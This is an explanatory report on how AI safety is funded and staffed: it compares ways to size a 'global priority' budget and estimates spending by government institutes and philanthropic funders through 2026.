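# What treating AI risk as a global priority would mean in budgets and staffing

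## What would calling AI risk a global priority commit anyone to?

AI safety is work meant to reduce severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to keep them under human control and protect them from theft. Other work in the field covers policy, governance and standards. Few people outside AI research had heard of AI safety before 2023, when public attention rose quickly. That year, the one-sentence "Statement on AI Risk" said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

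On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, released the *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single 22-word sentence, the statement calls for the world to make preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority", and it groups that danger with other threats to whole societies, naming pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement's signatories drew most of the attention. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three companies that build the most advanced AI systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. More than a hundred professors of AI did, along with specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

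The sentence commits its signatories to very little. It specifies no sum of money, no body to spend it and no deadline. Nor does it specify who should act, and a "global priority" could fall to governments, companies, foundations or all of them. Some of this vagueness was deliberate. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed one sentence instead of a longer letter because more people could agree to it. The Center's preamble gives the aim as opening up discussion and making it widely known how many experts shared the concern. Critics answered that signing required no sacrifice and that some signatories kept funding the technology they were warning about.

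In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went further than the statement itself. He argued that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that "the same level of effort" was necessary for future AI systems. That is close to a claim about resources, but the other signatories signed the one-sentence statement, not the press release.

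Many of the same people have since been more specific. Hinton, Bengio and Hendrycks all signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which its organisers launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on international prohibitions for AI, with enforcement, by the end of 2026, but it still doesn't specify a budget.

### Four ways to measure a priority

The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), the chapter of the US budget that explains its terms, defines the budget as a financial plan that also "indicates the President's priorities". But a government could turn a priority ranking into a budget for AI safety in at least four ways: matching the absolute spending on another priority, matching that priority's share of public budgets, spending in proportion to expected harm, or spending in proportion to what investors and companies put into building AI. Suppose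 a country spends $10 billion a year on pandemic preparedness, $8 billion of it public money, rates the expected harm from AI at half that from pandemics, and puts $90 billion a year into AI research and development. AI safety would then get $10 billion, $8 billion, $5 billion or, if the last method set it at one-third of AI research and development, $30 billion.

Equal absolute spending is the simplest of these and the closest to what Hendrycks asked for. It requires naming a field to compare against, because pandemics and nuclear war receive different amounts. It also takes existing budgets as given. If governments spend too little on pandemics, matching that figure would repeat the mistake, which is one reason to doubt that equal spending is the right goal.

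The standard of an equal share of public budgets leaves out private money and adjusts for the size of the country. A state with a budget of $100 billion that spends $50 million on AI safety makes the same proportional effort as the United States would with about $3.5 billion. The share also depends on which budget total is used. Of the roughly $7 trillion that the US government spent in fiscal 2025, only 27%, or $1,875 billion, was discretionary spending, which Congress sets through annual appropriations. Most of the rest goes to programmes such as Social Security and Medicare and to interest on the debt. A $1 billion programme is therefore 0.014% of all federal spending but 0.053% of the discretionary part. The choice of total does not change the ratio between two programmes of the same government, but it does affect comparisons between countries.

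Expected harm is probability multiplied by size. To set an AI budget on this basis, one multiplies the pandemic budget by the ratio of AI's expected harm to that of pandemics. The difficulty is in estimating the inputs, since anyone who thinks extinction from AI is ten times likelier than a neighbour does will arrive at a budget ten times larger. A low probability does not rule out a high priority either, because the harm could be very large. Researchers writing in The Lancet in October 2026 placed nuclear war and the malicious use of AI among 17 global threats to human health, according to Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) summarised the findings as showing that both dangers remain unlikely but that either would be apocalyptic in scale.

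Economists have also tried to estimate the value of reducing such risks directly, without using pandemics as a comparison. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from what people will pay to avoid a small chance of death. At a value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. Spread over the two decades in which the risk might arrive, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. In the paper's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States, 1% is more than $310 billion a year, and in some scenarios the justified amount exceeds 20% of GDP. Jones told Stanford's business school, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", but said it is far above present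 spending (Stanford GSB 2026).

Jones's 5% figure depends on how effective the spending would be. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, models a planner acting for the whole of society. Even on the low risk estimates associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year for a future in which the benefits of AI are certain and the danger is gone. No research programme can promise that, so the 10% is better read as the value of complete safety than as a proposed budget.

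The remaining measure compares safety work with AI development. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. It also cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. The ratio can also be set in computing power instead of money. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to safety research. A ratio is appealing because safety work grows as the systems do, but a slump in AI investment would lower the target even though the models already in use would be no safer. A third of research and development is also a much smaller sum than a third of all AI investment, which includes data centres.

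All four measures miss actions that cost a government little. Legislators can require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, make developers liable for foreseeable harm or license the most capable systems, all of which Bengio and colleagues recommend. Companies bear most of the cost of such rules. A head of government can also give the subject attention, as Rishi Sunak did as UK prime minister by sharing the 2023 statement and writing that the government was looking at it "very carefully". A country might therefore treat AI risk as a high priority while its accounts show little spending on it. But somebody has to read the incident reports and check the tests, and Bengio and colleagues expect the institutions that do so to need far more funding and talent than almost any current policy plan would give them.

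### Reading the money and the staff numbers

Staffing is easier to measure than budgets. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time for a year, or several part-timers who add up to that. A professor who spends a fifth of the week on AI safety adds one to the headcount but only 0.2 to the FTE total. Headcount therefore far exceeds FTE in any field that relies on academics, advisers and civil servants with other duties.

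News reports often confuse the stages of US government funding. A budget request is what the president asks Congress for, usually in February. An authorisation is a law that permits an agency to run a programme, and it sometimes caps what Congress may later provide. An appropriation is the law that lets the agency commit funds. Congress can appropriate more or less than the president requested, fund a programme whose authorisation has expired or never existed, or authorise a programme and give it nothing. Only an appropriation provides money, and Congress can still take it back, as it did with $9.4 billion in 2025.

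A US budget figure for the current year may also be provisional well into the winter. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, but since 1977 Congress has passed all its regular appropriations bills by that date for only three fiscal years. In the other years it has usually relied on stopgap laws that keep agencies funded at a specified level.

The most common mistake in comparing budgets is treating one-year and multi-year sums as equivalent. If one government announces $500 million over five years and another provides $200 million for a single year, the first sounds more generous but spends half as much annually. Dividing the total by the number of years gives a fair comparison, unless the funder has published a schedule. The same problem arises within a single budget, because agencies may spend money years after they are authorized to commit it. The president's budget for 2027 would give agencies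 $8,346 billion in new authority to commit money, 22% of which they would pay out only in later years. For a large building or procurement project, Congress generally has to provide the full cost of a usable stage at the start, so a new laboratory can make funding look high in one year and low in the years that follow.

Double counting happens when one funder pays another. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a grantmaking fund, which keeps $2 million for later and passes $8 million to a research institute. All three publish accounts, and a reader who adds up the foundation's grants, the fund's grants and the institute's spending gets $26 million from an original $10 million. Government accountants deduct certain payments between federal accounts to avoid this. For the three fields compared here, the rule is to count money once, at the original funder, and to count people where they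 work. International agencies need particular care because their budgets consist largely of contributions that also appear in the accounts of member states.

### What belongs to each field

| Field | Counted | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Research, testing, security, policy, governance and standards meant to reduce severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI | Ordinary product quality; general AI ethics, unless a source includes it |
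| Pandemic preparedness | Spending before an outbreak to prevent it, detect it or be ready for it | Emergency response; routine health care |
| Nuclear risk reduction | Non-proliferation, securing nuclear material, arms control, verification and related research | Building and maintaining weapons |

None of these boundaries is sharp. In AI safety, the hardest work to classify is done inside companies. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. A company can report a large safety budget by counting all such work, but the budget would be small if it included only work without commercial use. Published targets also differ in scope. The one-third that Bengio and colleagues ask for covers ethical use and bias reduction as well as catastrophic risk, so it is broader than the table's definition of AI safety. The 2023 statement is narrower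 than that definition because it concerns only extinction.

For pandemics, the total should include only what funders set aside for future outbreaks. A laboratory that tracks seasonal influenza every winter would also notice a new virus, so only part of its cost counts as preparedness. Emergency money is a bigger problem. Once an outbreak begins, governments pass extra appropriations that can be much larger than an ordinary year's budget, and some of that money pays for equipment and staff that remain useful afterwards. Including all of it would make preparedness look far better funded than it is in a quiet year.

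Which nuclear spending counts as risk reduction is a matter of argument as well as bookkeeping. Supporters of deterrence hold that nuclear weapons prevent war, and on that view the cost of the arsenal should count. Including it would dwarf every other item and spoil the comparison with AI, because the arsenal's counterpart is the building of advanced AI, which nobody counts as safety spending. Smaller disputes remain even if the weapons are excluded. Guards at a warhead plant, for instance, protect nuclear material from thieves, but they are there because the plant makes warheads.

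A broad definition of pandemic preparedness or nuclear risk reduction makes AI safety look less well funded by comparison, and a broad definition of AI safety does the reverse. Someone free to define one field broadly and another narrowly could produce almost any funding ratio.

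## How much do governments spend on AI safety?

Most of the public money labelled as AI safety goes to institutes that test advanced AI models and study their risks. None existed before 2023. Britain announced one that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, and the United States set up its own soon afterwards. The British institute now receives about $1.30 a year per UK resident, while the American one receives about three cents per US resident, even though most of the leading AI companies are American.

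### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It lists its funding on its website as £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year. Press reports often give a much larger figure. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the government's backing at £360 million (about $480 million).

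The two figures are compatible if the larger one covers several years. At £66 million a year, £360 million would last about five and a half years. UK AISI was two and a half years old when the article appeared in May 2026, so even if it had always spent at its current rate, it would have used about £165 million, less than half the total. American reports sometimes imply an annual budget closer to $80 million than $88 million, a difference small enough to come from rounding or the exchange rate.

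The staff figures also differ slightly. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees, while the AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff and also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The full headcount is therefore above 100, but neither source gives an exact figure.

Salaries probably take up less than half of UK AISI's £66 million budget. Employees below senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, so 100 people at the top rate would cost £14.5 million, under a quarter of the budget. Pensions, leaders' pay and the non-technical teams add to that, but a large sum remains for computing, contractors and outside research. UK AISI also mentions more than £15 million in grants, but this is not an annual figure and some of it may come out of the same budget, so it can't simply be added to the £66 million.

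UK AISI's budget does not include its priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers also use these facilities, so only a small part of the cost belongs to AI safety, but an institute that had to rent equivalent computing power would need a bigger budget to do the same work.

UK AISI's funding has bought access and expertise. Companies let the institute test models before release, and it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement. But the institute has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell it how they train their top models.

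Britain also funds AI safety, in a smaller amount, through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. ARIA announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme whose researchers look for ways to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Assuming the money is spread over four years, that is about £15 million ($20 million) a year.

### The United States in 2026

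The US testing body has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that this change moved the emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Budget documents from before then use an earlier name.

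Sources disagree on whether the centre's 2026 budget is $10 million, $11 million or $15 million. The $10 million figure comes from the appropriation. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the law, in which Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through the centre. NIST must therefore spend at least $55 million on AI in general, but it can spend less than the full $10 million on testing advanced models.

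The $11 million is a planning figure from NIST's 2027 budget request, where it is listed as the centre's "existing base". A base is normally the current year's funding adjusted for changes in pay and prices. That adjustment adds only 1.7% to NIST's AI budget as a whole, and the same increase would raise $10 million to only about $10.2 million. NIST probably also counts some of its other AI money towards the centre.

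The $15 million includes money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects and usually expects agencies to repay at least part of the money. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced $13.8 million for the Departments of Energy and Commerce, partly to establish AI safety standards. Energy's share was $3.8 million, according to Potomac Officers Club's *TMF Invests in Nuclear Upgrades, AI Safety Standards Development*, which leaves $10 million for Commerce. About half of Commerce's award would have to fall in 2026 to reach $15 million that year, and it is unclear whether it did. Because this was a single award from 2024, it is a poor guide to what the centre can count on each year.

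For comparisons, $10 million is the best figure, because it is the amount Congress provided. It equals about 0.0005% of US discretionary spending.

### The request for 2027

The president's budget for 2027 would raise the centre's funding by $16 million, to $27 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, including whether they can help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations.

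*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, gives a slightly higher figure of $28 million, probably because it adds the whole $17 million rise in NIST's AI budget to the centre's $11 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), a briefing for a hearing, splits that rise into $16.053 million for the centre and $0.947 million for pay and price changes across all of NIST's AI work. Adding only the centre's share gives $27 million.

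NIST would use the increase to create 34 posts, mostly for AI scientists, engineers and specialists in cyber offence. It expects these posts to provide only 25 FTE in the first year because recruitment takes time. Their pay and benefits would cost about $5 million, less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, other services, equipment and utilities. All of NIST's AI work together had 93 posts and an estimated 82 FTE in 2026, but the request does not list the centre's staff separately.

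Under the request, the centre would aim to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without the extra money, the target is four in 2027 and five by 2029.

The same budget request would cut almost everything else at NIST, reducing the agency's total from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of that drop comes from removing one-off projects that members of Congress added for 2026, but the cut is still 28% when those projects are excluded. In the programme that includes AI, quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. The administration evidently considers the centre more important than most of NIST's work, at least in its request.

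### What Congress has done

Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget. The House bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, about $4 million less than the president requested and $118 million less than in 2026. The summary by Gates and Szakal has no separate line for the centre. The centre's budget could still rise within that total, but NIST would have to cut other research further.

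The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft bill on 12 November 2026, after a long delay according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields that the bill's funding for NIST and two other agencies would support. The bill totals $81 billion, and the $27 million request for the centre would be 0.03% of that.

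The $27 million is only a request until Congress passes a full-year funding law. A stopgap law funds the agencies until 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as still unsettled.

Two other proposals would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, without appropriating any. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, $7 million less than the White House requested for 2027. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure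 and promised to work on it. Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed.

The $100 million also appears in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorise that amount each year from 2027 to 2029, after which the centre's legal basis would expire unless Congress renewed it. The draft lists 27 duties for the director, including licensing the private organisations that would audit AI companies. The director would also have to review developers' reports of serious safety incidents. Much of the increase would therefore pay for new responsibilities, and the budget for testing models might grow by far less than the headline figure.

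The draft would also let the director charge fees to auditors and to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to the cost of the centre's work. These fees may matter more than the authorisation, because the centre could spend them without waiting for an appropriation. That would protect the centre from the annual budget process but make it depend on money from the companies it examines.

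| Annual amount | Year | What it is | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | 2026 | Appropriation | Law |
| $11 million | 2026 | NIST's base for planning | In use for the 2027 request |
| $15 million | 2026 | Appropriation plus money from the Technology Modernization Fund | The share falling in 2026 is unclear |
| $27 million | 2027 | President's request | Congress has not decided |
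| $20 million | 2027–2032 | Authorisation in the House committee's bill | Approved in committee |
| $100 million | 2027–2029 | Authorisation in the Obernolte–Trahan draft | Proposal only |

Organisations outside Congress have also pushed for more money. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 25 other organisations, including two universities and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and the centre. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, although the centre tests OpenAI's models.

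### How much the US centre can do now

Besides its funding difficulties, the centre has lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Since then, the head of NIST has served as the centre's acting director while also running NIST.

The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Staff may still be testing models and sharing the results with other parts of government, but researchers, companies and foreign institutes cannot use unpublished results. The 2027 request also measures the centre's success by the number of reports it publishes.

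Some of its senior officials may also be leaving. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

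People disagree about whether this weakens the centre. Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others expect that working closer to the president would raise the centre's standing and perhaps its budget. The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director, so losing three senior people would substantially reduce its capacity if it does not replace them. If they keep doing the same work from a different building, little capacity is lost, but their salaries and output may be harder to trace in public accounts.

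### Other governments

The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore among the countries with similar institutes. South Korea also has one, and the European Commission has an AI Office. Most of these are smaller than UK AISI, and several are arrangements between existing organisations. The amounts below come from the governments' founding announcements, and later budgets may have changed them.

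Canada's 2024 federal budget provided C$50 million over five years for an AI Safety Institute, which is C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year. Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own institute in late 2025. If that covers four years, the usual period for an Australian budget measure, it comes to about US$5 million a year.

Singapore's government gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre it had set up in 2022 with S$50 million. Spread over five years, that would be about US$8 million a year. This is an upper estimate, because the funding predates the centre's safety role and the centre also works on privacy and other kinds of trust in technology.

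The EU's AI Office is the largest of the remaining bodies. The European Commission put its staff at more than 125 in 2025, at most slightly more than the number of technical staff UK AISI claims. The two are hard to compare because the AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, which UK AISI has no power to do, and promotes AI research and adoption in European industry. At an assumed $200,000 a person, 125 staff would cost $25 million a year, but only some of them work on severe risks, so spending on safety would be lower.

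The annual cost is unknown for the other five countries. Japan placed its institute inside an existing agency for information technology, and South Korea placed its own inside a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. France linked several public bodies without creating a new one. India chose a network of universities and other partners. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, also joins existing institutions. The host organisations pay some or all of the staff in each case, so every country spends something, but even a published budget for the institute would probably omit part of the cost.

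China is the most important of these gaps. Its companies make the best AI models whose weights anyone can download, and its government regulates AI heavily. Some of the officials who enforce those rules do work that would count as AI safety here, but others check models for political content, and a figure for China would have to leave them out.

### Research paid for by science and defence agencies

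Governments also pay for safety research through general science budgets, and this spending is the hardest to count. NIST is a small example. Its AI work received $56 million in 2026, about $45 million more than the centre's base funding. Some of the difference pays for ways to measure whether AI systems are secure and reliable, which can reduce severe risks, and some supports ordinary product standards, but the budget doesn't separate the two.

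An agency's appropriation for a single year can differ by more than a quarter from what it spends that year. According to its accounts, NIST had $51 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38 million. It then planned to commit $70 million in 2026, using leftover money to supplement $56 million in new funding.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of American university research, has a much larger budget than CAISI. In 2023 it opened a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn from data, partly funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Researchers can also use ordinary NSF computer science grants for safety work, but these grants have no common label, and the share of NSF research money that supports AI safety is unknown. As an illustration, 1% of the NSF's $7.2 billion research account for 2026 would be $72 million, more than seven times CAISI's budget,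 while 0.1% would be about $7 million.

That research could shrink even if CAISSI grows. The president's budget would cut the NSF's discretionary funding by more than half, to $4.0 billion. House appropriators backed a 20% cut, while the Senate committee proposed a modest increase. If a university group lost a grant, the field could easily lose as many researchers as a few new posts at CAISSI would add.

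Defence spending is even less visible. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded work on defending AI systems against attempts to deceive them, and intelligence agencies in several countries test AI for their own use. Some of this work is secret, and some concerns whether a weapon works as intended, which is closer to ordinary product quality than to preventing catastrophe.

### The public total

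The low total below includes only the annual budgets of the British and American institutes. The high total adds ARIA and the other countries' institutes with usable figures. It also includes all spending on NIST's AI work and the EU AI Office, as if all of it went to AI safety. Both totals use an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound, which is implied by the press figures above.

| Government or body | Staff | Low, $ million a year | High, $ million a year | Main uncertainty |
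|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | 88 | 88 | Shared computing is left out |
| UK, ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Unknown | 0 | 20 | Assumes four equal years |
| US, CAISSI and other NIST AI work | 82 FTE for all NIST AI work | 10 | 56 | How much of NIST's other AI work concerns severe risks |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | 0 | 25 | Assumes $200,000 a person; includes other work |
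| Canada | Unknown | 0 | 7 | Founding budget from 2024 |
| Singapore | Unknown | 0 | 8 | Includes other research; assumes five years |
| Australia | Unknown | 0 | 5 | Assumes four years |
| Japan, South Korea, France, India, China | Unknown | Not counted | Not counted | Costs lie within host organisations |
| NSF, defence and other research agencies | Unknown | Not counted | Not counted | No common label for safety work |
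| **Total** | | **98** | **209** | |

Governments spend roughly $100 million to $210 million a year on the work whose cost can be estimated. The true figure could be higher than $210 million because the two uncounted rows include China and the largest science agencies. Britain accounts for about 90% of the low total and, with ARIA included, about half of the high one. If Congress appropriated the full $100 million a year in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the low total would almost double.

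## How much do philanthropists and AI companies spend on AI safety?

Philanthropists spend far more on AI safety than governments do. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that 13 funders will give a combined $1.85 billion in 2026. That is almost nine times the high estimate of public spending. Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects directly, last updated its list of funders on 1 November. AI companies probably spend large sums too, but none of the leading ones publishes a safety budget.

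### Growth since 2017

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, counting only money from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. These estimates are too rough to show year-to-year changes, partly because people who track grants often record a multi-year grant in full in its first year. For example, a five-year grant of $11 million to a research centre at Berkeley raised the figures for 2021.

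*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives a total of $111 million for 2024. The total includes $10 million from the National Science Foundation, which is public money, and $9.9 million in research grants from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder, with $64 million. It mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

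The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking put its 2024 commitments much higher, at $168 million, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The difference probably comes from grants missing from Coefficient's public database and from its broader definition, which also counts security work and programmes that bring people into the field. Its figure would raise the 2024 total to about $216 million. Spending grew by an average of 43% or 57% a year between 2017 and 2024, depending on which total is used. It then rose much faster, to about $566 million in 2025, and Manifund expects it to more than triple in 2026.

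### The funders in 2026

The first two columns of figures below come from Manifund. The last is a more cautious estimate for 2026, based where possible on grants and gifts that funders have already announced. It excludes work that is clearly not AI safety.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million | Cautious figure for 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 527 |
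| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 33 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | 100 | 60 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 54 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Unknown | 10 | 0 |
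| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | **849** |

Coefficient's entry matters most. For 2025, Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million). Coefficient's own figure for that year is $351 million. The $1 billion for 2026 comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a May post in which Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser expected about that much from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In September, Coefficient confirmed that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August.

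Coefficient's public lists showed only $287 million for 2026 by mid-October. Manifund found three large grants missing from them: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions; more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that would draw mathematicians into AI safety. Adding these brings the traceable total to $527 million. The rest of the billion may be grants that Coefficient had not yet published or still planned to make before the end of the year.

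The OpenAI Foundation's spending is harder to assess. The foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme. Manifund's figure of $250 million is a guess for the full year, based on that sum and on the foundation's plan to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. By November the foundation had not published a list of the grants.

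It also hasn't explained how it divides the money among the four areas. The cautious figure includes only a quarter of the $130 million, the assumed share for model safety. That may be too strict, because defending critical systems against AI-assisted hackers can also prevent severe harm from AI. But the biosecurity programme covers protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which would help against any pandemic and fit better under pandemic preparedness.

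The next three entries rest largely on stated targets:

- Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. A staff member reported that it directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The $200 million for 2026 comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down, so the cautious figure assumes no growth.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give "up to $100m" in 2026, but that covers all its causes, including animal welfare. The cautious figure again repeats 2025.
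- The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, wrote in an August job advertisement that it had "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026 and aimed for about $100 million by December. Raising money is not the same as granting it, and Astralis gave $100 million in grants as its goal for 2027.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) provides better evidence because it publishes its recommendations. Its main 2026 round recommended $63 million across 115 grants, with $34 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $29 million from Moskovitz. Not all of this money is for AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which classifies recipients based on their websites, estimates that 86% of the 2025 money went to AI. The same share of the 2026 round would be $54 million.

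Among the smaller funds, Lightcone Commons expects its first round of grants to reach about $45 million, though it had published no results by November. Manifund gives two figures for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026: $40 million in the bulletin, based on private communications, and $25 million in Trace, its database of grants. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of Trace's cause labels and that some of its fund totals are guesses. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners by November.

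### Money promised, money passed on and money out of sight

Both 2026 totals consist mostly of commitments, and recipients will spend part of the money in later years. Redwood's grant covers two years, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, received $68 million for three. Together the grants add $138 million to the 2026 commitments but only about $58 million to annual spending. If every grant in the table lasted two years, recipients would spend about $1.2 billion this year, which is half of the 2025 total plus half of the 2026 total.

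Funders can also fail to provide the money they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign of the money, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. Staff time may also limit spending, and Coefficient describes it as the main limit on its work.

The overlaps identified between rows come to at most about $48 million, less than 3% of the expected total. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund's website in 2026, so that money appears in two rows. Coefficient finances BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and makes small grants, so BlueDot's row may duplicate some of Coefficient's spending. Moskovitz's $29 million for SFF and roughly $5 million for Lightcone Commons may also be part of Coefficient's billion. Longview could add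 a larger overlap, because the donors it advises may also give through other funds in the table.

Counting more private giving would raise the total. The $1 billion excludes small foundations and the dozens of other AI safety funders that Coefficient advises, some of whom have billions to give. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, made $7 million in grants in 2025, though not all of them were necessarily for safety research or policy. The true total for 2026 could therefore exceed $1.85 billion, but correcting most of the known errors would lower the estimate. A reasonable range for commitments is $0.85 billion to $1.85 billion, and they will reach the upper half only if Coefficient comes close to its target.

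### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of what Manifund expects for 2026. Its share falls mostly because the forecasts for other funders are large, and those forecasts are less certain than Coefficient's. On the cautious figures, its 2026 share is 62%. The five largest funders account for 89% of the expected 2026 total.

Some organisations rely entirely on Coefficient. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution named Coefficient as its only funder at the start and hoped to attract others once its research had shown results. FAR.AI, another research non-profit, has a wider range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, but one of the five, a fund set up by AI companies, now appears to be closing.

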